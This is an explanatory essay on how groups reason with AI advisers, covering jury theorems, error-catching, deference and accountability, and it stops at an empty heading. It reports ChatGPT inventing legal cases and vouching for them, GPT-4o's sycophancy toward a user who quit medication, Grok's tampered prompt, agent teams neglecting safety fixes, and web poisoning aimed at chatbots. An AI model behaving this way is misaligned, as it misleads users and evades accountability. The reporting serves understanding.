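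The example depends on a delicate balance between two effects. When the leader is wrong, the two voters are always both right or both wrong. When the leader is right, they differ more often than they would by chance, which offsets the first effect. A large group could not maintain this balance. On questions the leader gets right, the correlation between the two voters is −0.28. If every pair in a group of five had that correlation, 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ would be negative, and so would the variance of the group's average, which is impossible.

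Estlund also offers a more general rule, which is more useful. For voters and leaders who are right at least half the time, he holds that deference is compatible with independence if the voters' accuracy is at least as high as the rate at which they agree with the leader. Accuracy and agreement both include the cases in which leader and voter are right. They differ only on the leader's errors, where accuracy counts the voters who are right and agreement counts those who are wrong. If *b* is the voters' accuracy on the leader's errors, then

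accuracy − agreement = (1 − *a*) × (2*b* − 1)

This is zero or more exactly when *b* is at least one half. Estlund's rule is therefore another form of the one-sixth test, because at *d* = 1/6 the residents are right 65 percent of the time and agree with the adviser 65 percent of the time. Their errors are not strictly independent at any *d* above zero. But when *d* is below 1/6, a large enough group still gets the benefit that Condorcet promised, because most of its members are right even when the adviser is wrong.

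Estlund illustrates the danger with a reader who agrees with seven out of ten *New York Times* editorials but is no better than chance at picking which seven. When the newspaper is wrong, this reader is right only 30 percent of the time, so a large electorate of such readers would repeat the newspaper's every error. Another reader might agree just as often but know where the newspaper tends to go wrong. Members who can recognize when an adviser is wrong protect the group, however closely they follow the adviser the rest of the time.

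This ability may be hardest to keep when the adviser is good. *Are good leaders truly good?*, a 2023 paper in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, argues that Condorcet's theorem can fail when the leader's opinions are reliable. In the town, for example, a resident who is right 60 percent of the time and can't tell which of the adviser's answers are wrong does best by always following it. When every resident does this, the result is the bottom row of the table. The group does worse only because the adviser is less accurate than the independent majority. If the adviser were right 99 percent of the time, copying it would make the group more accurate too, but nobody would be left to catch its errors.

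### Panels of AI advisers

People who doubt one chatbot can ask several. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates what they should expect to see, assuming at first that the advisers are independent and equally accurate. With 20 advisers that are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time. But at least two advisers end up on each side in about 61 percent of cases, so the user often sees a divided panel whose majority is correct. If advisers are less than 80 percent accurate, such splits become more common than correct majorities as the panel grows. For advisers that are right 70 percent of the time, this happens once the panel has 14 members.

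A majority is also less reliable when the vote is close. The majority of that 14-member panel is right about 94 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6, so it is reasonable for a user to trust a narrow result less. Sasahara and colleagues have no data on how users react to splits, and leave that to experiments.

A unanimous answer is the best result a panel of independent advisers can give. Five such advisers, each right 90 percent of the time, will all be wrong on one question in 100,000, and their unanimous answers will be wrong about once in 59,000 times. But the user can't tell from the agreement alone whether the advisers are all right or all wrong. Sasahara and colleagues point out that advisers with similar errors can be unanimously wrong far more often than independence would predict, even when none of them has malfunctioned.

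Suppose the five advisers share a flaw that makes them all wrong on 5 percent of questions, but they err independently on the rest, and each is still right 90 percent of the time overall. Their unanimous answers are then wrong about once in 15 times. With 20 such advisers, unanimous answers are wrong more than 13 percent of the time, which makes them less reliable than a single adviser, who is wrong 10 percent of the time. On questions the flaw doesn't affect, at least one of the 20 would usually be wrong, so unanimous agreement makes it more likely that the flaw affected the answer.

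Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent advisers would. Too few splits, which they call a dissent deficit, can be a sign of shared errors. But chatbots can also agree because a question is easy, such as naming the capital of France, so one has to allow for difficulty before inferring shared errors.

If a user asks one model the same question many times without changing its settings, the answers behave like tosses of one weighted coin. On a question where the model has a 40 percent chance of being right, asking more often makes a wrong majority more likely. The user can't tell from the size of the majority whether it is wrong, because a model with a 60 percent chance of being right produces majorities of each size just as often.

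### Groups that settle too early

Voting and averaging combine opinions that people already hold. Hutchins used computer simulations to study what happens when people talk while still forming their opinions. Smart, Sycara and Richardson describe the type of model he used in *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition*. Each simulated person is a network of possible beliefs. Compatible beliefs strengthen each other and incompatible ones weaken each other until the network settles on a coherent interpretation. Hutchins linked several of these networks into a community and varied how strongly they influenced one another.

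Even alone, each network showed confirmation bias, which Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, describe as a tendency to seek out and trust information that fits one's existing beliefs and to resist information that doesn't. Without communication, networks with different background assumptions, evidence or starting points could still reach different interpretations, so the community explored several. As Hutchins made the networks more persuasive, they rushed in groups to whatever interpretations were available. According to Hutchins, in *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence*, they then responded "only a little to additional evidence from the environment." Smart and colleagues explain that each network was under pressure to match the others, so outside evidence counted for less. The effect was strongest when the networks communicated from the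 start.

Keeping people apart is not enough, because a group can't use its members' differing errors unless it combines their interpretations. In a passage reposted as *Communications' Role in Hierarchy* (2020), Hutchins considers a group in which one member decides for everyone. The others may together have explored many more interpretations than the leader did, but if the group never combines these, "the wider search might as well have never happened."

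Hutchins's networks were much simpler than people, and when he asked whether real human communication could ever be rich enough to cause such trouble, he answered only "perhaps." He did cite a 1982 experiment in which groups of witnesses described a suspect more completely than individuals did, but with significantly more false details. In a later simulation, reported in *A Model of Collective Interpretation* (Gavetti and Warglien, 2015), paying attention to others improved a group's interpretations up to a point, after which pressure to conform made them worse. Groups needed more of this attention when they faced a new kind of situation, but too much of it was especially harmful when the situation was ambiguous.

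Groups can also go wrong when every member reasons correctly. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) explains this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which color they think is more common. Suppose you are fourth and draw two blue marbles and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red." The first must have drawn mostly red, which at least balances your own draw, so you sensibly say "red" too. The third person would have said "red" whatever they drew, so their announcement told you almost nothing. Everyone after you hears more people say "red" but gets hardly any more evidence than the first couple of draws provided. Economists call this an information cascade, and laboratory groups behave much as the theory predicts. However, some people stubbornly trust their own draws, which helps those who come later.

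A group's accuracy also depends on who talks to whom. When equally reliable people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts, the group does worse if a few members have many more contacts than the rest, because those members' first guesses get too much weight. Two experiments that Zollman reviews found this bias in real groups. A chatbot that a whole town consults is an extreme case of such a well-connected member. But if some members are more reliable, the group does better when they also have more contacts. This is consistent with the small gain in the table when residents followed the adviser 5 percent of the time.

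Zollman's best-known models, from 2007 and 2010, concern groups that have to gather evidence as they go. For example, doctors might have to choose between an old treatment and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each doctor uses whichever seems better so far and shares the results. If every doctor sees every result, a run of unlucky early results can lead them all to drop the new treatment, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show their mistake. If each doctor hears from only a few others, some are likely to miss those results and keep using the new treatment. A group with fewer connections can therefore be more likely to reach the right answer.

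Later work has narrowed this result. Zollman reports that the extra diversity matters mainly when a problem is hard, such as when the options are nearly equal or the results vary a lot. On easy problems, people find the answer anyway. Experiments in which networked groups searched for good solutions have also found that limiting information sometimes helps. Reducing connections is only one way to preserve a variety of approaches. Even confirmation bias can do it, since a stubborn doctor keeps trying a treatment that others have given up on. All of these methods slow agreement, and some can split a community into camps that distrust each other. The delay may be acceptable when doctors are comparing two similar drugs, but not when a town's bridge might collapse tomorrow.

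## Where errors enter and who can catch them

Voting and averaging can cancel errors without anyone finding them, but on a navigation team somebody has to notice a bad bearing. Seifert and Hutchins observed Navy teams that made many mistakes and caught nearly all of them. They thought some error was unavoidable, because experienced sailors leave and their replacements can learn to work with the team only by doing the job. The ship stayed safe because other people were in a position to see the mistakes.

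### Four conditions for catching an error

To catch an error, a person needs access to the error or some sign of it, enough knowledge to expect something different, and enough attention to compare the two. Seifert and Hutchins add a fourth factor, perspective, because people who use the same information for different purposes notice different things. A bearing taker can report an absurd number without noticing, but the plotter has to draw a line with it and sees that something is wrong.

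The Navy's career path also helped sailors catch errors. They started by taking bearings and moved up to recording and then plotting, the same order in which information passed through the team. Whoever received a bad number had therefore once done the job that produced it, and could often guess what had gone wrong. Seifert and Hutchins doubt that anybody planned this.

One of their examples shows how useful such experience is. At noon, with the ship already west of the harbor, someone asked a novice how far west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. The novice marked the point four hours' sailing from the harbor. A more experienced quartermaster who was watching objected that the ship couldn't sail west to that point and still be back in time. He saw that the novice had solved an easier problem, so he could explain what was missing.

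Some ships also had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watched the work without doing any of the computing. He checked whether the team's result fitted the world outside. This left one fewer skilled person to do the computing, and an error might go further before he noticed it. A busy team also could not count on catching errors at its usual rate, because people under stress made more mistakes and had less attention to spare for one another's work.

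### When an AI drafts and a person approves

A person who asks a chatbot for a draft and then approves it mostly sees a finished text, while the evaluator, whose role is otherwise much the same, could watch the whole process. Links to sources restore some access if the reader opens them.

People often consult a chatbot about things they don't know, so they often can't catch its errors. Even an expert lacks the advantage of the plotter, who came up through the ranks and knows how a tired sailor misreads a dial, because no approver has ever produced text the way a language model does. A lawyer's experience with human assistants is misleading here, since an assistant who cites a court decision in detail has normally seen it somewhere, while a language model can invent one.

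Checking also takes a lot of attention. A draft that takes ten seconds to produce may take an hour to check, and a person who checks every line loses much of the time the system saved. If the drafts are usually good, most of that checking finds no errors.

The approver may be the weakest check on errors. On the ship, the plotter had to use the bearing, which exposed the error, but a person can approve a letter without using it. Checking only whether the text sounds right is a weak test, because language models are very good at producing text that does. Computer code is a partial exception, because somebody eventually runs it, and that can expose errors.

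Catching a mistake on the ship also trained the sailor who had made it and anyone who overheard. Correcting a chatbot's draft usually fixes only that draft. The developer may train a later model on such corrections, but the user cannot count on it.

### An invented case goes to court

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, asked ChatGPT for earlier court decisions that would help Mata's case, and it produced several that did not exist. The error entered at this step, because a citation can look plausible without referring to a real decision.

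Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT said yes. He later told the court that he had not realized the system could invent cases. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that federal court. LoDuca had access to the citations and knew how to find a court decision, but he paid no attention to whether the cases existed and did not look them up.

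Mata's lawyers filed the brief on March 1, 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of the cases. They needed to read the decisions to answer the argument, much as the plotter needed to use the bearings. Judge Kevin Castel could not find the cases either and ordered Mata's lawyers to supply copies, but they handed in texts that ChatGPT had also written. On June 22, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, lists ten invented authorities in this case.

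The programmer and blogger Simon Willison expected the publicity to warn other lawyers off. Two years later, when the database held 116 cases, he called that expectation naive (Willison, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held an estimated 712 cases by December 29, 2025, and that judges were complaining that the problem distracted from the merits of their cases. TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives a count of 1,545 on June 4, 2026.

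These counts include only errors that somebody caught. An article on Social Science Space described the 719 cases then in the database as a tiny fraction of US litigation, but noted that courts may fail to detect others. The growth could reflect more invented citations, more vigilant courts or both, and nobody knows how many invented citations go undetected.

Some of the errors are also harder to catch than those in *Mata*. Charlotin lists a British tribunal case from November 2025, *Munir*, in which a lawyer cited one invented decision and misrepresented four others. A quick search exposes an invented decision, but somebody has to read a real one to discover that it doesn't support the argument. Specialist tools that retrieve legal documents before answering reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh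 and colleagues that found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in such tools, though developers may have improved them since the tests.

### How often people catch a planted error

Experimenters can count the errors people miss by planting those errors themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The tempting answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. About a third of the people worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the right answer on about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the rest.

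People working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People who could use the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent right when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8 percent of the time. They were also more confident than the people working alone (77 percent against 65), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

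Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They consider it broader than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. But the figure of 79.8 percent exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that people often reach unaided. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a fairer measure. The answers also don't show how much anyone thought, since a participant who weighed the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would give the same answer as one who copied it without reading.

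In another of their experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, while participants without these incentives rejected 20.0 percent. Checking that a five-cent ball and a $1.05 bat cost $1.10 takes only seconds, so inattention probably explains many of the errors participants missed. Because the experiment combined money with feedback, it can't show which helped.

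Even these motivated people got only 45.5 percent right on a puzzle when the chatbot was available and wrong, compared with 64.2 percent without it. If a large group with these averages had voted on the answers, the chatbot would have turned a correct majority into a wrong one.

Outside the laboratory, people often don't find out whether an AI's answer was correct. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with an AI assistant that argued for an answer the experimenters had assigned. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to accept the answers of a consistently wrong assistant 21 percent of the time and those of a consistently right one 67 percent of the time. Without feedback, they accepted the wrong assistant's answers 48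 percent of the time and the right one's 38 percent of the time. The conversations alone evidently did little to help them tell the two assistants apart.

People can notice that an adviser is unreliable without knowing why. In the first of these experiments, participants with feedback recognized that the bad assistant had often been wrong. But they were about as inclined to think it had made honest mistakes as to think, correctly, that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The quartermaster could diagnose the novice's error because he understood how novices think, but these participants had no such understanding of the assistant. A user who mistakes tampering for an occasional slip may keep relying on the system for other questions.

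Professional training helps people catch AI errors less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 46 percent. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors given ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73 percent, while those given error-free advice scored about 85 percent. Both studies included far more errors than a good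 system would make, so they measure how people respond to a wrong answer rather than how often they will encounter one.

A person and an AI together can still do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI alone. In identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Combinations did worse on decisions than on tasks where people created something, such as a text.

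The AI systems in those experiments are now outdated, but Shaw and Nave's results suggest that the pattern persists. Participants with access to the chatbot averaged about 51 percent, compared with 50 for the chatbot itself and 46 for people working alone. If they had behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90 percent of the time, they would have scored 0.9 × 71.0 + 0.1 × 31.5, or about 67 percent. That is much better than working alone but much worse than copying every answer, mainly because they consulted the chatbot on only slightly more than half the puzzles.

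Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* attributes poor results from combining people and AI mostly to people not overriding bad suggestions. But this calculation shows that ignoring good suggestions can do more harm, and the same article mentions research in which experienced users distrusted AI too much. It also describes a 2021 study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. An explanation shows the reader more of the system's case for its answer, but usually doesn't give them an independent way to test it.

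### When another AI does the checking

People who lack the time to check a draft can hand the job to an AI, which doesn't get bored. There are plenty of errors to find. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models in October 2026 scored 65 percent on average on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models had met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This makes them poor judges of their own drafts, and if a person corrects a draft and then asks the same model which version is better, it may choose the uncorrected one.

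Dividing the work among several AI agents creates another difficulty. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much to favor safety over cost. In some runs one agent did all the work, while in others a manager agent split it among eight coding agents that used the same model.

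With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, so they discovered fewer of its failures. When they discovered one, they were less likely to try to fix it and more likely to treat it as somebody else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use when bystanders each leave an emergency to the others.

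Averaged over the five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team's. Once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, only about 4 points of this gap remained. More than half of the gap disappeared when they added the last factor, attempts at a fix. The size of each drop depends partly on the order in which they added the factors, but the large drop at the last step suggests that access and knowledge are of limited use to a checker who doesn't feel entitled to act. Seifert and Hutchins's sailors, by contrast, seemed to take responsibility for every part of the work they could contribute to.

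The evidence was weaker on a second task, in which agents built a program that recommends news articles. Teams again did worse on safety, but diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap instead of the largest. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help on either task, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most effective measure was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and give every agent a written safety specification.

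A checker also needs something besides the text to check against. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes 936 AI agents that spent 12 weeks doing research and criticizing one another's studies. Reviewers that read only the manuscripts missed errors in the underlying code, but the agents caught flaws that such reviews had missed because they ran the code and data. The agents also routinely corrected their own preliminary claims in public.

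### Errors that people miss and AI catches

AI can be a safeguard as well as a hazard, because people make plenty of mistakes that it can catch. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. In some visits, a tool built on an OpenAI model read the clinician's notes in the background and warned of possible errors, leaving the decision to the clinician. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The study, which OpenAI helped run, found no clear difference in how patients said they were doing afterward.

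The tool fits Seifert and Hutchins's conditions rather well. It had access to the notes of every visit, and its checking didn't lapse when the waiting room was crowded. The clinicians examined the patient and recorded their own judgment before seeing the tool's comments, so they could compare its warning with that judgment. Schwartz, by contrast, began with ChatGPT's answer and had no view of his own about whether the cases existed.

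Software is also well suited to catching invented citations, since it can look up every case in a brief without fatigue. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker based on his own database. But people who use a warning system also learn to relax when no warning appears, even though the system may have missed an error. If every clinic in a country used the same tool, an error it couldn't recognize could pass without a warning in all of them.

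## Who holds authority when people reason with AI

The clinicians in Nairobi made the final decision about every patient, regardless of the software's warnings. That is one kind of authority. A source can also have authority because it is worth believing, and a person can have it because they are accountable for the result.

Suppose a hospital uses software that checks chest X-rays for tumors, and in tests it misses fewer of them than the hospital's doctors do. It marks one patient's X-ray as clear. A doctor glances at the image, agrees and signs the report, and the patient is later found to have lung cancer. The software was the more reliable source on whether the image showed a tumor, although it was wrong this time. The doctor had the final decision, because she could have ordered a more detailed scan. She and the hospital must answer to the patient. Now suppose the hospital pays for a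 further scan only when the software finds something suspicious. Whoever wrote that rule then makes the final decision, but the doctor still has to answer for it.

### Believing what one cannot check

Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone who has good reason to accept its word in place of their own judgment. Deference means adopting the source's answer because the source gave it, without judging the reasons oneself.

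Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that deferring to experts is often rational, though it can sound lazy. He lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburetor. He could look into any one of them, but he doesn't have time to look into them all. Hardwig holds that a layperson's belief is rational if they have good reason to think an expert has good reasons for it, even if they can't understand the expert's reasoning. People who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

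A layperson can compare experts, but mostly by asking other experts, which lengthens the chain of dependence. Hardwig adds that the chain must end with somebody who has the evidence, and that the case for a claim doesn't get stronger when one more person learns that an expert supports it. If a million people believe a claim because the same cardiologist told them, the evidence for it is still only what that cardiologist has.

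Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, summarizes a book in which she goes further, arguing that an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons rather than being added to them. She calls this pre-emption. People should defer in this way when they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the matter out themselves. Zagzebski wanted to show that even the Catholic Church's teaching authority is compatible with thinking for oneself, so she bases authority on the judgment of the person who defers. Jones and colleagues found that this judgment can be poor when people get no feedback on an assistant's answers.

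The hospital example shows why pre-emption is attractive. Suppose the software reads 90 percent of X-rays correctly and the doctor 80 percent, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 26 X-rays in every 100, and the software is right on 18 of those. If the doctor overrules it in a random half of the disagreements, she is right 85 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if she always accepts its answer.

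The doctor's own reading of an X-ray is still worth having. When she and the software agree, they are right 97 percent of the time, but the software is right only 69 percent of the time when they disagree. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to order another scan, and she can notice it only if she forms her own opinion.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects pre-emption for AI systems. A user may know something that the system never considered, but its good record tempts the user to assume that it did. Lange also thinks that AI systems give fewer signs of being out of their depth than human experts, who may hesitate or contradict themselves. He would have users treat an AI's answer as one reason among others. In practice, his rule is to defer unless

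- the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable,
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors,
- a comparably reliable source disagrees, or
- the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

If the patient has been coughing up blood for a month, the doctor should want the scan, because the software's assessment was based only on the image. Lange's rule suits a tool that does one job, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot, which hasn't been tested on most of the questions people ask.

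### Can an AI be an authority?

Zagzebski's account concerns what an authority believes, and it is doubtful that language models believe anything. The philosopher Rico Hauswald nevertheless saw strong similarities between how people rely on experts and how they rely on chatbots. According to *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025), Hauswald considered denying that AI systems can be authorities or crediting them with beliefs, but chose to redefine authority instead. On his account, deferring to an AI means treating its output as a sign of truth strong enough to settle what to believe.

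Hauswald's definition may be too broad. Bell (2026) points out in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that it would make a tree's rings an authority, because they are a reliable sign of the tree's age. Bell prefers to reason about an AI as if it were a human witness, unless the two differ in a way that matters to the question. For example, someone choosing between two chatbots can compare their track records and look for biases, as with two human experts. Bell also mentions agreement among experts as a guide, but the comparison is weaker there, because chatbots trained on much the same text may agree for that reason alone.

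Mizrahi objects that language models are "bullshit machines," using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for what people say without caring whether it is true. In the title of a reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Hauswald asks why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. That is a fair question, since a thermometer can be reliable without caring about the truth. Mizrahi also argues that language models can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility for their output. But this confuses being worth believing with being answerable, since a thermometer can be worth believing even though it can't answer for its readings.

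Other critics allow AI a limited role. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that an AI system can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions. They do grant it weak authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a notice about their paper from IBME, a bioethics institute in Zurich. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, concludes that a language model can sometimes be a credible expert but never a credible ordinary witness, such as a friend who mentions that a road is closed.

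Bell suspects there may be no fact of the matter about what an epistemic authority is, and much of this dispute does seem to be about what the term means. A user needs to know how often the system is right on questions like the one at hand. That is easy to find out for tree rings, which bear on only a few questions, but much harder for a chatbot, which produces equally confident prose about almost anything.

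### Answers without reasons

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that a group can lose reflective knowledge by relying on AI, even when the answers are right. Hila distinguishes reflective knowledge, in which people grasp why something is true, from true beliefs that merely come from a reliable source. For example, students can accept a mathematician's word that infinities come in different sizes, but on Hila's view they have reflective knowledge of it only once they understand the proof.

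For Hila, a group has reflective knowledge if its members understand the reasons in their own fields and keep checking that their other sources are reliable. They don't all need to understand every proof. Commuters cross a bridge without checking the engineering, and the engineers rely on equations that other people derived. Hila worries that language models pass on conclusions people have already reasoned out, without access to the reasons. If people in every field handed their reasoning over to such systems, nobody would still know why the answers were right. The systems would also have less reliable material to draw on.

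Ordinary reliance on experts meets this standard less often than one might think. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or vouched for every part of it. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had good evidence that it worked, much as a hospital has good evidence for its X-ray software after testing it on thousands of patients. It seems right to say that those doctors knew aspirin relieves pain. But they lacked Vane's explanation, which was useful because it also showed why the drug irritates the stomach and helped researchers look for drugs that irritate it less.

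Hila's claim that language models only transmit knowledge is out of date. AI systems now prove theorems that no person had proved before, and a computer program can check such a proof line by line. Hila allows that AI can suggest new hypotheses, but holds that these count as knowledge only once people can explain them. This seems too strict for a checked proof, since mathematicians can know that a theorem is true before any of them understands why. If some of them then study the proof, the group gains reflective knowledge that did not originate with a person. If nobody does, the group is in the position Hila describes. The argument therefore gives one person little reason not to defer to an AI, but it gives a profession reason to make sure somebody still works through the reasoning.

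### Who takes the blame

The doctor who has to sign the report but can't order a scan is in what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone. A person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography in business, notes that unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral one protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

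In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel to take over if necessary, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, but they also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment and inadequate supervision of its operators.

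Some people who take the blame for an AI's mistake did have control. Mata's lawyers could have looked up the invented cases before filing their brief, so their fine is not an example of a moral crumple zone. It would have been one if their firm had made them file fifty AI-written briefs a day, too many to check. Blaming the wrong person also makes it harder to learn from a mistake. If the hospital disciplines the doctor but doesn't fix the software, the same error can happen again at any hospital that uses it.

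Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a related problem for research teams. Philosophers of science largely agree that scientists who can't check one another's work need to trust one another, and that such trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do, which an opaque AI tool can't. Sparrow and Flenady's condition seems too strong, since a thermometer of unknown make that has always been right can still give good reason to believe that it is cold. But people who accept responsibility have a motive to be careful, and everyone else knows whom to ask when something goes wrong.

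### Two changes that reached everyone

The company that runs an AI system can change its answers for all users at once. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Users soon noticed that the chatbot had become absurdly flattering and posted examples online. In one, it congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the update was a mistake, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

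OpenAI explained on May 2 that it had combined several changes to the model's training. One of them rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like to hear that they are right. The company believed that together the changes had weakened the training signal that used to keep flattery in check. The update had passed the usual tests and done well in a small user trial. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the release was not their decision. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

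The other change was to Grok. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody altered the instructions for the version that replies to people on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave Grok a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got a reply about South Africa. By the next day the replies had largely stopped. xAI said that an unauthorized change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process, but did not name the person. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten its reviews and have staff watch for bad answers around the clock.

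People noticed this change quickly because it was clumsy. If Grok had brought up the claims only when someone asked about South Africa, users might have assumed this was its usual answer. An earlier instruction, in February 2025, had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. It affected far fewer answers, and users discovered it because they could get Grok to display its instructions. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

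### False sources from outside

People with no access to an AI company's systems can also try to influence its chatbots' answers, by filling the web with false articles that may end up in a model's training data or search results. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect they are meant for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots often repeated the network's false claims. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested several chatbots later that year and found that this was rare. When chatbots did cite the network, it was mostly on obscure questions about which reliable sources had published little. Alyukov and colleagues thought these gaps explained the problem better than successful manipulation did.

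The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because results depend heavily on the questions asked. A network that can influence only obscure topics has little effect on most conversations, but users are least likely to recognize a false claim on those topics. Gutoreva and colleagues note that people judge a claim partly by keeping track of where it came from. A chatbot can search, select and summarize sources in a single reply, so a reader who wouldn't trust a claim on an unfamiliar website may accept it from a familiar chatbot. False articles can also affect several companies' systems at once, because those systems all draw on the same web.

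### What a central operator changes

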